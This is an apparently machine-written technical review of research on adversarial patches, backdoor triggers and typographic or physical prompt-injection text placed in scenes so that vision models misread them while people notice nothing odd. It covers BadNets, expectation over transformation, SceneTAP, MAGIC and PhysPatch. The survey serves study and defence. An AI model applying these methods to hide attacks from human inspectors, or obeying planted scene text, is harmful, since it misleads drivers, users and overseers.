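# Placing adversarial objects in real scenes so that they blend in

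## What an adversarial object is, and what it takes to blend in

An adversarial object is a patch, sign, texture or ordinary-looking item that causes a computer-vision model to make mistakes when it appears in a picture. Researchers build these objects to learn how vision systems fail and to test defences. Many of the early ones were garish coloured squares that anyone would notice. Nobody has fully solved the harder problem of automatically placing an object in a photographed or reconstructed scene so that it looks like it belongs there and still causes the model to make mistakes.

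Adversarial objects target several kinds of model. An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list; the class with the highest probability becomes the label. An object detector also has to locate objects. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), divides the image into a grid and outputs five candidate boxes for every cell. Each box has a position, a size, a score for each class and an "objectness" score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object. A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. It can process writing in a scene, so that writing can also cause errors. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put written instructions on physical objects,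 tested ten models, and reached success rates of up to 98%.

### Patches and triggers

An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern, limited to one region of the image, optimised to make a model err. It exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training, without any tampering with the model.

A backdoor trigger works only on a model that someone has tampered with. Usually the attacker adds altered examples to the training set, each with the trigger and a label the attacker chose, and the model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this with a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. Even after Gu and colleagues retrained a tampered US sign classifier on Swedish signs, the trigger cut its accuracy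 by 25% on average.

This difference matters for blending in. An optimiser determines what a patch looks like, and without constraints it tends to produce a pattern that would look out of place on a real sign. A trigger can be almost anything, because the model learns to respond to it, and Gu and colleagues noted that this freedom could make it less noticeable than a sticker designed to fool a network without a backdoor. But backdoor attacks are also the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

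### From the toaster sticker to camouflage

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the patch and made no attempt to hide it. Most earlier attacks had spread small changes across the whole image. Brown and colleagues instead replaced part of the image with a pattern designed to be extremely salient to a neural network and to work in any scene, so the attacker would not need to know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in view. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a sticker of the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Their explanation was that a classifier has to give one label to an image that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick out the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. A picture of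 an actual toaster, used as a control, worked much less well.

They didn't worry about looks because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a passer-by who noticed the sticker might take it for art. That argument still holds where nobody is watching, but on a public road somebody usually is, and a road crew that notices a sticker can peel it off. In *REAP*, a benchmark of patches on road signs, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a patch ten inches square or larger is likely to draw attention and may therefore be less of a threat in practice.

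Researchers were designing discreet adversarial objects before the toaster patch. *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) described printed eyeglass frames that defeated face recognition and were meant to be inconspicuous, and Brown and colleagues disguised one of their own patches as a tie-dyed peace sign that kept much of its effectiveness. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists a later attack that disguises its patches as road stains, while *IAP* (2025) describes patches meant to be invisible to people. Disguise and invisibility are different goals. NIST says a trigger object may be "imperceptible or innocuous" to humans, but an object that blends in need only be innocuous, so people can see it as long as they don't find it suspicious.

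### The compositing equation

Compositing means combining a separately made object with an image of a scene to form one picture. Most methods for digital insertion use some version of this equation:

$$x' = M * T(p) + (1 - M) * x$$

$x$ is the original photograph, $x'$ the finished one and $p$ the picture of the object. $T$ is a transformation that moves, scales, rotates, warps or relights $p$ and places it on a canvas the size of $x$. The mask $M$ is a grid of the same size, with 1 at every pixel the object covers and 0 elsewhere. The asterisk means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where $M$ is 1, the second term is zero and the object appears, while the rest of the photograph is unchanged. In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021), the only transformation in the equation is padding the patch to the size of the photograph. Hingun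 and colleagues fitted a separate transformation to each road sign in their collection.

Anything that makes an insertion convincing must come from $T$ and $M$, but they cannot supply every effect. Outside the mask, $x'$ equals $x$ exactly, so the object casts no shadow or reflection on its surroundings. A binary mask also leaves a hard edge. Realistic compositing therefore needs further steps.

*Making Images Real Again* (Niu, Cong and colleagues, 2021), a survey of image compositing, sorts the faults of composite images into inconsistencies of geometry, appearance and semantics. *Hybrid Generative-Discriminative Object Placement* (2026) still starts from the same list of faults in simple cut-and-paste. For adversarial objects, it helps to split geometry into position and perspective, alongside light (appearance) and meaning (semantics). A suitcase hanging in mid-air has the wrong position.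 A car seen from one angle beside a bus seen from another has the wrong perspective, even if both stand on the road. An object photographed by day looks pasted in a night street because the light is wrong, and a zebra does not belong in a living room, however well it is lit.

Meaning is the least settled of these because it rests on common sense, which people can dispute. For example, a car in water could be sinking after an accident, but Niu and colleagues count it as a misfit because such events are rare. The need for common sense is one reason to use language models as planners that choose where to put the object.

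An adversarial object's pixels also carry the attack, and every correction for realism changes those pixels, so making the object blend in can weaken the attack. A furniture retailer pasting a sofa into a photo of a customer's living room doesn't have this constraint. When Hingun and colleagues left out the step that matched their patch to the scene's lighting, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points against the detector YOLOF and by 14 against another detector, Faster R-CNN.

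### Three uses of compositing

The same equation serves three purposes, and a composite that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

One is to simulate the world while a patch is still being optimised. Thys and colleagues wanted a patch that would hide people from a detector. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians to get a box around each person, then pasted the current patch at a fixed position relative to each box, with random changes of angle, size, noise and brightness. They ran the detector again on the results, used the scores of the people it still found to work out how to change the patch's pixels, and repeated the cycle. The optimiser must be able to calculate gradients through $T$, and $T$ must produce plenty of variety, but the pictures don't have to convince a person.

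Composites can also serve as tampered training images, as in the Post-it note example. The composite may have to pass as a genuine photograph if someone looks through the dataset, and the trigger must be consistent enough for the model to learn.

Compositing is also used to test finished models, and for that purpose the image should match what a camera would have recorded. Hingun and colleagues argue that much earlier testing fell short because it pasted patches at random positions with simple transformations, much as one does during optimisation. Their benchmark contains 14,651 real signs, each with its own perspective and lighting. With a 10-by-10-inch patch, attacks on YOLOF succeeded 88.6% of the time on synthetic signs and 38.9% of the time on real ones. The ranking of sign types by vulnerability also differed, so reducing the synthetic figures by a constant would not correct them.

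### Surviving the printer and the camera

A digital insertion only has to look convincing in the image, because the finished pixels go straight to the model. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes a physical attacker as someone who can change things in front of the camera but cannot touch the sensor or the data behind it. A real sticker on a real wall automatically has the right perspective and shadows, which makes the physical case easier in one respect. But the sticker's pattern must still work after printing, at distances and angles the attacker did not choose, and despite camera noise.

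The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of optimising the object for one view, it optimises the average over many. In the form that Brown and colleagues gave it for patches, rewritten in the notation above,

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; T \sim D}\left[\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid M * T(p) + (1 - M) * x\big)\right]$$

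The patch $\hat{p}$ maximises the average, written $\mathbb{E}$, of the log-probability that the model assigns to the target class $\hat{y}$ once the patch is in the photograph. The average covers photographs $x$ drawn from a collection $X$ and transformations $T$, including position, drawn from a chosen distribution $D$. The mask moves with the patch. In practice, the optimiser takes a few fresh samples at each step and follows their gradient.

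The original formula also had a term that penalised the average visible difference between the altered object and the unaltered one. Brown and colleagues dropped this term for their basic patch because there was no original for the patch to resemble.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. They also reported that the wider the range of transformations an object has to withstand, the more its appearance generally has to change, which directly affects how well it can be concealed.

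Two penalties often accompany EOT. The non-printability score adds up, over all pixels of the patch, the distance from the pixel's colour to the nearest colour $c$ in a set $C$ that a printer can produce:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{i,j} \min_{c \in C} |p_{i,j} - c|$$

That is the version of Thys and colleagues. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in the supplement to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, multiply the distances to all printable colours instead of taking the smallest, and sum over the distinct colours in the pattern. Either score is zero when every colour is printable. The smoothness penalty, or total variation, grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels:

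$$L_{tv} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{u_{i,j}^2 + v_{i,j}^2}$$

Here $u_{i,j}$ is the difference in value between the pixel at row $i$, column $j$ and its neighbour in the next row, and $v_{i,j}$ is the difference from its neighbour in the next column. The penalty is used because cameras have trouble capturing abrupt jumps from one pixel to the next, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) explains. Thys and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of both penalties and the highest objectness score in the image.

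These penalties do not ensure that a patch looks natural. A pattern can be smooth and printable but still lurid, and *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) calls patches made in this conventional way conspicuous. The penalties also do little to widen the range of views from which a patch works. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) placed patches in scenes rebuilt by 3D Gaussian splatting (a method that represents a scene as many small coloured blobs) and viewed them from many positions. Without EOT, the patches almost never worked away from the view used to make them. Geometric transformations accounted for most of the improvement with EOT, while changing the weight on either penalty made little difference to where the patches worked.

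### Success rates, access and stealth

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images on which the attack achieves its aim, and it depends heavily on what is counted. The turtle was classified as a rifle in 82% of photographs and as something else wrong in another 16%, so the same photographs give 82% for a targeted attack and 98% for an untargeted one. Hingun and colleagues count only signs that the detector found before the patch was added, and measure the share of those it then missed or misclassified. Yuan and Zhang measure the share of all views within a given range of distance and angle. Models also fail on difficult views with no patch present, so for some attacks they subtract that failure rate and call the remainder attack gain. A control is useful in any case. In the pedestrian experiment, the optimised patch cut the share of people detected from 100% to 26%, but a patch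 of random noise cut it to 87%, so some of the lost detections were not due to the optimisation.

Success also depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute the gradients that EOT needs. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, and either queries it and studies the outputs or builds the patch on other models, hoping it will transfer to the target. NIST regards white-box tests mainly as a way to measure the worst case. Lack of access tends to make a patch more visible. When Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a commercial recognition app, it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the image.

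Stealth towards people is a separate property from stealth towards detection software. Researchers measure the first by asking people to rate whether an object belongs in the scene, whereas software looks for traces in the pixels. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) describes one such detector, and the defence in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) locates the suspicious region and paints over it. Such software may still detect a pattern that a pedestrian takes for a faded label. The reverse can presumably happen too. The same 2023 paper mentions an attack that uses ordinary, meaningful stickers and gets its effect by computing where to put them. Software that looks for strange textures would find little there, though a person might find the sticker's position odd. Detection software has a poor record against attackers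 who know about it. NIST cites work that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and a later finding that detecting them is as hard as building a model that resists them.

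## Choosing where the object goes

A program must choose an object's position before it can scale, warp or relight it. The position affects both how strongly the model under attack responds to the object and how natural the object looks to people. Fooling the model and looking natural often require different positions. For example, a sticker across a dog's face may well stop a classifier from recognising the dog, but it would look out of place to people.

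### How much position matters

Many early attacks fixed the patch in a corner or over the centre of the object. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) tested whether position matters, using a dataset called PatchMap. They moved ten ready-made patches, each optimised for a different target class, across photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection for classifiers, without altering the patterns. Keeping the patterns fixed helps show how much position contributes, which is hard to tell when an attack optimises pattern and position together, as many do.

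Each photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels. The patches came in three sizes (squares of 50, 25 and 10 pixels) and moved two pixels at a time over a grid of 112 by 112 positions. At each position, Kimhi and colleagues recorded the label and the confidence of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Their success rate for the position in row $k$ and column $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k,\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tilde y_{i,k,\ell}\neq \hat y_i\right]$$

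$N$ is the number of images that the classifier labels correctly without a patch, $\hat y_i$ is its label for the clean image $i$, and $\tilde y_{i,k,\ell}$ is its label for the same image with the patch at that position. The bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree, so any wrong label counts as a success.

They also worked out how many images had at least one position where the patch caused an error. A 50-pixel patch covers about 5% of the picture. At that size, the "electric guitar" patch had such a position in 94% of images and the "plate" patch in 84%. At 10 pixels the figures were still 71% and 69%, although a patch of that size covers only 0.2% of the picture. (The paper gives 2%, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is 0.2%.)

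Those are worst cases from a search over thousands of positions, and PatchMap has no plain grey square as a control. Some of the errors may therefore come from the patch hiding an important detail, or from images that the classifier barely got right without it. The benchmark is probably less exhaustive than its description suggests. Testing every position on the 112-by-112 grid for all 1.5 million combinations of image, patch and size would take about 19 billion tests. Kimhi and colleagues ran about 110 million, enough for fewer than 9,000 complete maps. They discarded positions where the patch would hang over the edge, but that cannot account for such a large reduction.

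Finding the worst position by trial and error takes thousands of queries per image, so Kimhi and colleagues proposed a shortcut. A segmentation network estimates, for every pixel, which kind of object it belongs to or whether it is background. If $g(x)_b$ is the estimated probability of background at each pixel of image $x$, then $S = 1 - g(x)_b$ is a map of how likely each pixel is to belong to some object. The patch goes where it covers the most object:

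$$(k^{*},\ell^{*})=\arg\max_{k,\ell}\;\sum_{\text{pixels}} S * \mathrm{Shift}_{k,\ell}(M)$$

$M$ is a square of ones the size of the patch, and $\mathrm{Shift}_{k,\ell}$ centres it at row $k$, column $\ell$. The rule needs no access to the classifier under attack.

With the 50-pixel plate patch, it raised the success rate on ResNet-50 to 46%, compared with 39% for random positions and 32% for the best of four fixed offsets from the centre. Across the four ordinary classifiers tested, the average gain over random placement was 6.5 percentage points in the paper's table, though the figure in its text is eight. The gain was three points on a ResNet-50 hardened by adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images.

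On ResNet-50, the rule raised the success rate by seven points, a small part of the 45-point gap between random placement and the best position in each image. The patch had a successful position in 84% of images. Kimhi and colleagues found that the most damaging positions are usually on the object, but that much of the object is not especially vulnerable. Covering the main subject of a photograph also makes it hard for the patch to blend in.

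Two papers from 2026 also choose the position by the model's sensitivity, regardless of what the patch would be attached to. *InfraQR* (2026), on vision-language models for infrared images, slides a plain grey square along the edge of the picture, keeps the position where it most weakens the match between the picture and its correct description, and then optimises a pattern for that spot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) uses a robot-control model's attention weights, which link the words of an instruction to regions of the camera image, to place the patch in an influential region.

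### Finding a surface

A printed patch has to be on a surface, and Nder and Hedna (2025) built this requirement into their placement method in *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems*. They attacked a classifier that labels the inside of a cargo trailer as empty, medium or full. Their trailers were computer models, so their program had the exact shape of every surface.

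It casts a dense set of rays from the camera into the trailer and collects the points where they meet a visible surface. Because the rays start at the camera, the camera can see all of these points. It then discards points on surfaces that are too small or that the camera sees at too shallow an angle, picks one of the remaining points at random, and lays the patch flat there.

The patch's pattern comes from a version of expectation over transformation. At each step, the program samples a new trailer and position, renders the image, runs the classifier and adjusts the pattern. The renderer, Mitsuba 3, is differentiable, so the program can calculate how changing the pattern would change the classifier's output under the scene's lighting and viewing angle. Nder and Hedna generated 5,910 scenes with varied lighting, camera poses and cargo. The classifier scored above 99% on each class without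 a patch, and the attack had white-box access to it.

Patches optimised in 3D made the classifier label an empty trailer as full in 84.94% of cases and a full one as empty in 30.32%. Nder and Hedna also optimised patches in 2D, warping each one onto a finished picture with a homography, the 3-by-3 matrix that maps a flat surface to its appearance from a given camera position. This version left out shadows, indirect light and anything standing in front of the patch, and its success rates were 26.51% and 10.11%. The homography came from the same 3D placement, so the difference is due to rendering, not placement. Nder and Hedna did not compare their placement rule with unrestricted placement, so it is unknown whether the rule helps or hurts the attack.

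A geometric rule like this prevents mistakes such as a patch floating in mid-air or one on a narrow edge. But it treats all large, visible, flat surfaces alike, so it would allow a brightly colored square in the middle of the trailer floor. Nder and Hedna acknowledge that larger, higher-contrast or multiple patches tended to work better but were easier for an inspector to notice. They tested only in simulation. A single photograph also has no 3D model for the rays to hit, so a program has to estimate the surfaces first, which is part of matching perspective.

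### SceneTAP: words on a plausible wall

Researchers have used language models to judge whether a notice would look normal on a particular wall. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used one to plan typographic attacks, in which written words in a scene lead a vision-language model to a wrong answer. Earlier attacks put the word in the centre of the image or in a white margin, where anyone would see that it had been added. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending against typographic attacks, traces them to a 2021 finding that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could follow a misleading label instead of the contents of the picture.

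In one of two small initial experiments, Cao and colleagues took 100 questions about photographs that the model LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly and put a word in the centre of each picture. The words differed in whether they could answer the question and whether they fitted the scene. For "What is on this left wrist?", "bracelet" did both, "tattoo" could only answer the question, "bench" only fitted the scene, and "Jessica" did neither. Words that did both worked best, and those that did neither worked worst.

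The other experiment moved a fixed word across two photographs in ten-pixel steps and measured how far the model favoured the wrong answer over the right one. The word had the most effect near whatever the question was about. For a question about the colour of a towel, for instance, "gray" was strongest around the towel. Two photographs are not much evidence, but the result agrees with PatchMap, where the most damaging positions also tended to be on the object.

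SceneTAP has three stages, and GPT-4o does the planning in all of them. The planner receives the photograph, the question and the correct answer.

The first stage chooses the misleading text. It looks for the parts of the scene that matter to the question, picks a wrong answer that would be plausible there, and shortens that answer to at most three words. If the question has two options, the wrong one becomes the text.

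In its second stage, SceneTAP chooses the place using set-of-mark prompting. This avoids asking a language model for exact pixel coordinates, a task it may do poorly. A segmentation model divides the photograph into regions and prints a number on each one. The program then drops regions too small for text. The largest rectangle that fits inside a region must be at least a twelfth of the picture's width and height, or a fifteenth for driving scenes. The planner then describes a place in words, such as the wall above a freezer, and gives the number of the matching region.

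Before finalizing its choice, the planner checks that the surface is one where writing could plausibly appear, such as a banner, a cabinet or a T-shirt, and not grass, water or a face. It also checks that the text is close enough to the subject of the question to have an effect, but doesn't alter the feature the question is about.

In the third stage, the planner writes a caption for the finished picture, for example that the word "veggies" is on the wall above the freezer. TextDiffuser, a diffusion model that can generate legible text, then redraws the chosen region to match the caption. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it in steps, and TextDiffuser can fit the letters to the surface as it draws them.

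Cao and colleagues tested the results on GPT-4o and three open-source models, using two-choice questions about objects, attributes, counting and common sense, and open questions about everyday and driving scenes. These are their average success rates:

| | No attack | Centred text | Text in margin | SceneTAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions | 12.36% | 29.12% | 26.45% | 44.32% |
| Open questions | 47.19% | 47.93% | 47.39% | 62.10% |
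| GPT-4o, all questions | 15.83% | 23.44% | 19.05% | 33.79% |
| Open-source models, all questions | 26.04% | 39.6% | 38.08% | 56.58% |

By the formal definition, an attack succeeds when the model answers with the inserted word. An untouched picture has no inserted word, so the "no attack" figures must be the share of questions the model gets wrong anyway. That share is nearly half on open questions, and SceneTAP raises it by about 15 points. On two-choice questions, SceneTAP raises it by 32 points.

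The individual results for open questions average about 46% with no attack and 48% with centred text, slightly different from the stated averages. For MiniGPT-v2, one of the open-source models, the rates for attribute and counting questions are identical to two decimal places in all four conditions, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem is large enough to change the ranking.

SceneTAP was not always the most effective attack. When the task was to recognise an object, centred text fooled LLaVA in 43.8% of cases and SceneTAP in 39.4%. A word in the middle of the picture can hide part of the object, and Cao and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for succeeding that way. SceneTAP gives up some of that advantage by putting the word on a plausible surface.

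GPT-4o scored each picture's naturalness on ten yes-or-no criteria, worth one point each. SceneTAP averaged between 4.72 and 6.14 points depending on the dataset, while centred text got 0.77 to 3.28 and text in the margin 0.07 to 2.01. SceneTAP was clearly better than these methods, which made no attempt to blend in, but it still failed about half the criteria. Only one criterion directly concerns whether the text is on a suitable surface. Most of the others concern light, shadow, perspective, texture, font, colour and edges, so badly drawn letters would score poorly even on a well-chosen wall. GPT-4o also did SceneTAP's planning, so a blind spot that led it to choose a strange position could also lead it to approve the result.

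Cao and colleagues also tested the attack on LLaVA, adding its components one at a time. Planned text helped on open questions, where the attack could target any wrong answer. Moving the text from the centre to a planned position raised the success rate further. The review step, which makes the position more natural, lowered the success rate slightly, but it stayed above the rate for centred text. Drawing the text with the diffusion model raised it again.

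That last result suggests that realism does not always weaken an attack. The attack works only if the vision-language model reads the word, and text that looks like part of the scene is still readable. Optimised patterns are more fragile. For example, patches became less effective when Hingun and colleagues matched them to the light on real road signs. The ablation does not show why diffusion helped SceneTAP, however. The redrawn text may have been more effective because it looked more realistic, or because it was larger or clearer.

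SceneTAP also needs a surface for its text. Cao and colleagues say it may work less well in natural scenery, which has few such surfaces, and suggest adding a suitable object first. They tested the method physically by printing the planned text, attaching it at the planned spot and photographing the scene again, but they present only four cases.

### Patches from diffusion models

To attack an object detector, the planner has to place a picture instead of a word. *MAGIC*, by many of the same researchers, builds on a finding about where such pictures can come from.

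Sato, Yue and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, asked image generators for stop signs with an essential feature wrong, such as a blue stop sign, a square one or one with another word on it. Detectors often still classified the results as stop signs. The researchers used no optimisation and needed no access to the detectors. They call this the natural denoising diffusion attack and their collection of images NDDA.

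One study varied four features that people rely on to recognise stop signs (shape, colour, text and surface pattern) in 16 combinations, with 50 images for each, and ran five detectors on the images with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The detectors reported a stop sign in 88% of cases on average when the image generator DeepFloyd IF had changed only the text, and in 32% when it had changed all four features. With all four changed by another generator, DALL-E 2, the figure was only 6%, so the effect depends heavily on the generator.

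Sato and colleagues attribute the effect to "non-robust" features, patterns that help a model predict the right label but mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary images and a second on images processed to remove such features. Both recognised 93% of the stop signs generated from a normal prompt. With all four features changed, the first classifier still recognised 78%, but the second recognised only 61%. This supports the explanation, though Sato and colleagues say their evidence on the cause is incomplete.

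They also showed 82 people images and asked whether each contained a stop sign. For the DeepFloyd images with altered text, only 7% of answers were yes, hence the claim that the attack is stealthy to 93% of people. But only 65% of answers were yes for photographs of real stop signs, and 56% for generated signs from a normal prompt, so the participants were evidently strict or the pictures were hard to judge. More importantly, someone who sees a sign with the wrong word may well answer no and still find it very odd. A study of blending in would have to ask whether the object looks odd.

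In a physical test, a Tesla Model 3 displayed a stop sign for 8 of 11 printed images. Sato and colleagues had chosen those 11 for their high scores on detectors. The images worked less reliably at other distances, so the researchers did not consider the attack an immediate threat to fast-moving cars. A program that reads the sign and checks for the word "stop" caught 92% of the DeepFloyd images with altered text, with 4% false alarms, but did much worse when a different feature was altered.

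### MAGIC: generate, place, check and repeat

In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) tested NDDA patches in a real scene. They pasted each patch onto a black canvas and into a street photograph, at the same position and size, and ran the detector YOLOv5 on both images. YOLOv5 generally wrongly detected fewer patches as stop signs in the street photograph, whichever features the generator had changed. The same was true of patches from the image generator Midjourney.

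The scene also affected detection. With position and size unchanged, the detector classified one patch as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene but missed it in another. Xing and colleagues then tried four sizes at nine positions and found that position mattered a lot for small patches but little for large ones. PatchMap reports a similar pattern. On ResNet-50 with the plate patch, the gap between random placement and the best position was 45 points at 50 pixels and 60 at 25 pixels. A discreet patch will usually be small, so its position matters more.

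MAGIC handles generation, placement and checking with three agents, which are separately instructed uses of GPT-4o:

- The generation agent writes a prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion, asking for a picture that a detector will label as a chosen object but that a person will see as abstract art.
- The deployment agent looks at the scene with numbered regions, as in SceneTAP, and chooses the patch's position and size. The program then resizes the patch and pastes it in.
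- The examination agent runs the target detector on the result, while a separate language model scores the naturalness of the position and size from 0 to 1. If either result is too low, the agent suggests changes and the process starts again.

The stopping rule is

$$c_i=\mathrm{AND}\big(D(I_i)\geq\theta,\;E(I_i)\geq\delta\big)$$

$I_i$ is the picture after round $i$, $D$ is the detector's confidence that the patch is the chosen object, and $E$ is the naturalness score. The thresholds are $\theta$ and $\delta$, and the loop ends when both conditions hold.

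Xing and colleagues tested MAGIC on six street photographs, one from each camera of a test vehicle, with three detectors. A patch succeeded if the detector labelled it a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.5. In the first scene, MAGIC succeeded 80.66% of the time on average. The best NDDA patches reached 45% at random positions and 46.66% at positions chosen by the deployment agent. In the other five scenes, MAGIC scored between 79.33% and 90.66%.

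This comparison favours MAGIC, because it can retry using the detector's response, while an NDDA patch gets only one attempt. If each attempt had a 45% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 83% of the time. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but retrying alone could account for a gap of this size. A fairer baseline would be the best of several NDDA patches, chosen with the same number of detector queries as MAGIC.

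The NDDA patches also allow a cleaner test of the planner, since only their position and size change. Across the six scenes, the best average with planned placement was between 1.7 and 6.6 points higher than the best with random placement. That is about the size of the gain from PatchMap's segmentation rule, which needs no language model. At a stricter confidence threshold of 0.8, reported only for the first scene, planned placement was two to three points worse than random. Xing and colleagues say they designed the deployment agent mainly for stealth. By that standard the results are good, because the planner found more sensible positions while weakening the attack little or not at all.

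Their ablation tells a more complicated story:

| Version | First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|---|
| Generation agent alone | 3.33% | 1.33% |
| With planned placement | 5.33% | 5.00% |
| With detector feedback | 45.00% | 50.00% |
| Complete MAGIC | 80.66% | 84.00% |

Placement made almost no difference for patches that didn't already work. Detector feedback made the largest difference, and the complete system did much better than feedback alone. The last row of the table adds both planned placement and naturalness feedback, so their effects can't be separated. Feedback may be more useful when the patch stays in a sensible part of the scene from one round to the next, but nobody has tested that.

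MAGIC's average naturalness scores were between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.20 to 0.40 for NDDA patches at random positions and 0.50 to 0.77 for NDDA patches at planned positions. The scores come from the same kind of judge that decides when the loop may stop, so high scores are partly a result of selection. The judge also considers only position and size, so a patch can score close to 1 and still plainly look pasted in. MAGIC does not relight patches or blend their edges, which Xing and colleagues list among its limitations.

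The physical tests covered a few roads and a parking area. The patches worked there, though generally at lower confidence than in the digital images. Xing and colleagues show individual cases but do not give a success rate over many trials. SceneTAP's planner never receives the target model's answers, so its success does not depend on repeated attempts against the target, and its evidence is stronger in that respect.

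### Successors and unknown questions

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, combined a language-model planner with conventional optimisation. Their target was a vision-language model describing a driving scene, and the aim was to make it mention a stop sign that wasn't there. GPT-4o again picks a numbered region. The program finds the region's centre and builds a smooth hill around it, whose height $\Phi$ at first depends only on a pixel's distance $r$ from that centre:

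$$\Phi(r)=e^{-r^{2}/2\sigma^{2}}$$

The patch covers every pixel where $\Phi$ is above a threshold, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the hill in $\Phi$. During optimisation, the threshold rises, shrinking the patch until it covers about 1% of the picture. The program also raises $\Phi$ wherever extending the patch would help the attack, which changes the patch's outline. The optimiser thus refines the planner's rough placement.

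The pattern may differ from the original surface by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. PhysPatch only changes how an existing surface looks, so it doesn't have to find a place for a new object.

On 992 driving scenes, Guo and colleagues' attack succeeded 40.3% of the time against GPT-4o, 26.1% against GPT-4.1 and 14.5% against Claude Sonnet 4, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer matched the target. The strongest competing method reached 34.3%, 24.1% and 13.4%. Guo and colleagues confined the competing patches to the same region, so the advantage must come from the patch's pattern and shape. They didn't test whether the region GPT-4o chose was better than a random one. In ten real scenes, printed patches succeeded three times against Llama 3.2 (five when inserted digitally), twice against GPT-4o (five), twice against Gemini 2.5 Flash (three) and once against Claude Sonnet 4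 (two).

SceneTAP makes an assumption that is hard to defend outside a benchmark. Its planner knows the question and the correct answer, whereas someone putting up a sign would rarely know what a stranger is going to ask an assistant about it. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), on vision-language models in wearable devices, assumes that the attacker knows only the type of scene. If $s$ is that type and $Q_s$ the range of questions people are likely to ask there, the aim is to find

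$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q_s}\left[A\big(f(q,\,g(x;\pi))\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the text together with its position, size and orientation, $g(x;\pi)$ is the scene with that text in it, $f$ is the model's answer to question $q$, and $A$ measures whether the answer serves the attacker. The objective uses the same idea as expectation over transformation, but averages over questions instead of views. The candidate texts have to seem natural in that type of scene.

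Ling and colleagues' method also does not use the user's question. It selects the text in advance and searches separately for effective places to put it. In two simulators, Habitat and Embodied City, it succeeded at least 70% of the time across the tasks, environments and models they tried. So an attacker does not need to know the question, at least when the text is an instruction to the model, because an instruction can work whatever the user asks. A wrong answer such as "veggies" only works for one kind of question.

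Text in images can still mislead vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which typographic attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared misleading text in the picture with misleading speech and misleading text in the prompt. Text in the picture was most effective against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with success rates of 49.82% and 56.72%, while text in the prompt worked best against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures don't isolate the effect of putting the text in a sensible place.

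## Matching perspective and light in a single photograph

Once a program has chosen a surface for the object, it has to draw the object as the camera would have seen it there. A square patch on a road sign seen from one side should be taller along its nearer edge, and a patch in the shade should be darker and have less contrast. A single photograph doesn't directly record the scene's shape or the lights' positions, but a program can estimate the effects of both if the photograph contains something with a standard appearance, such as a stop sign.

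### Four points fix the perspective

A homography takes a point $(u,v)$ on the flat patch to a point $(X,Y)$ in the photograph:

$$X=\frac{h_1u+h_2v+h_3}{h_7u+h_8v+1},\qquad Y=\frac{h_4u+h_5v+h_6}{h_7u+h_8v+1}$$

The matrix has nine entries, but multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the mapping, so programs normally set the last one to 1, leaving eight unknowns. Each matched pair of points, such as a corner of the flat sign and the same corner in the photograph, gives one equation for $X$ and one for $Y$. Multiplying by the denominator makes both equations linear. Four pairs give eight equations, which have a single solution as long as no three of the points are on one line.

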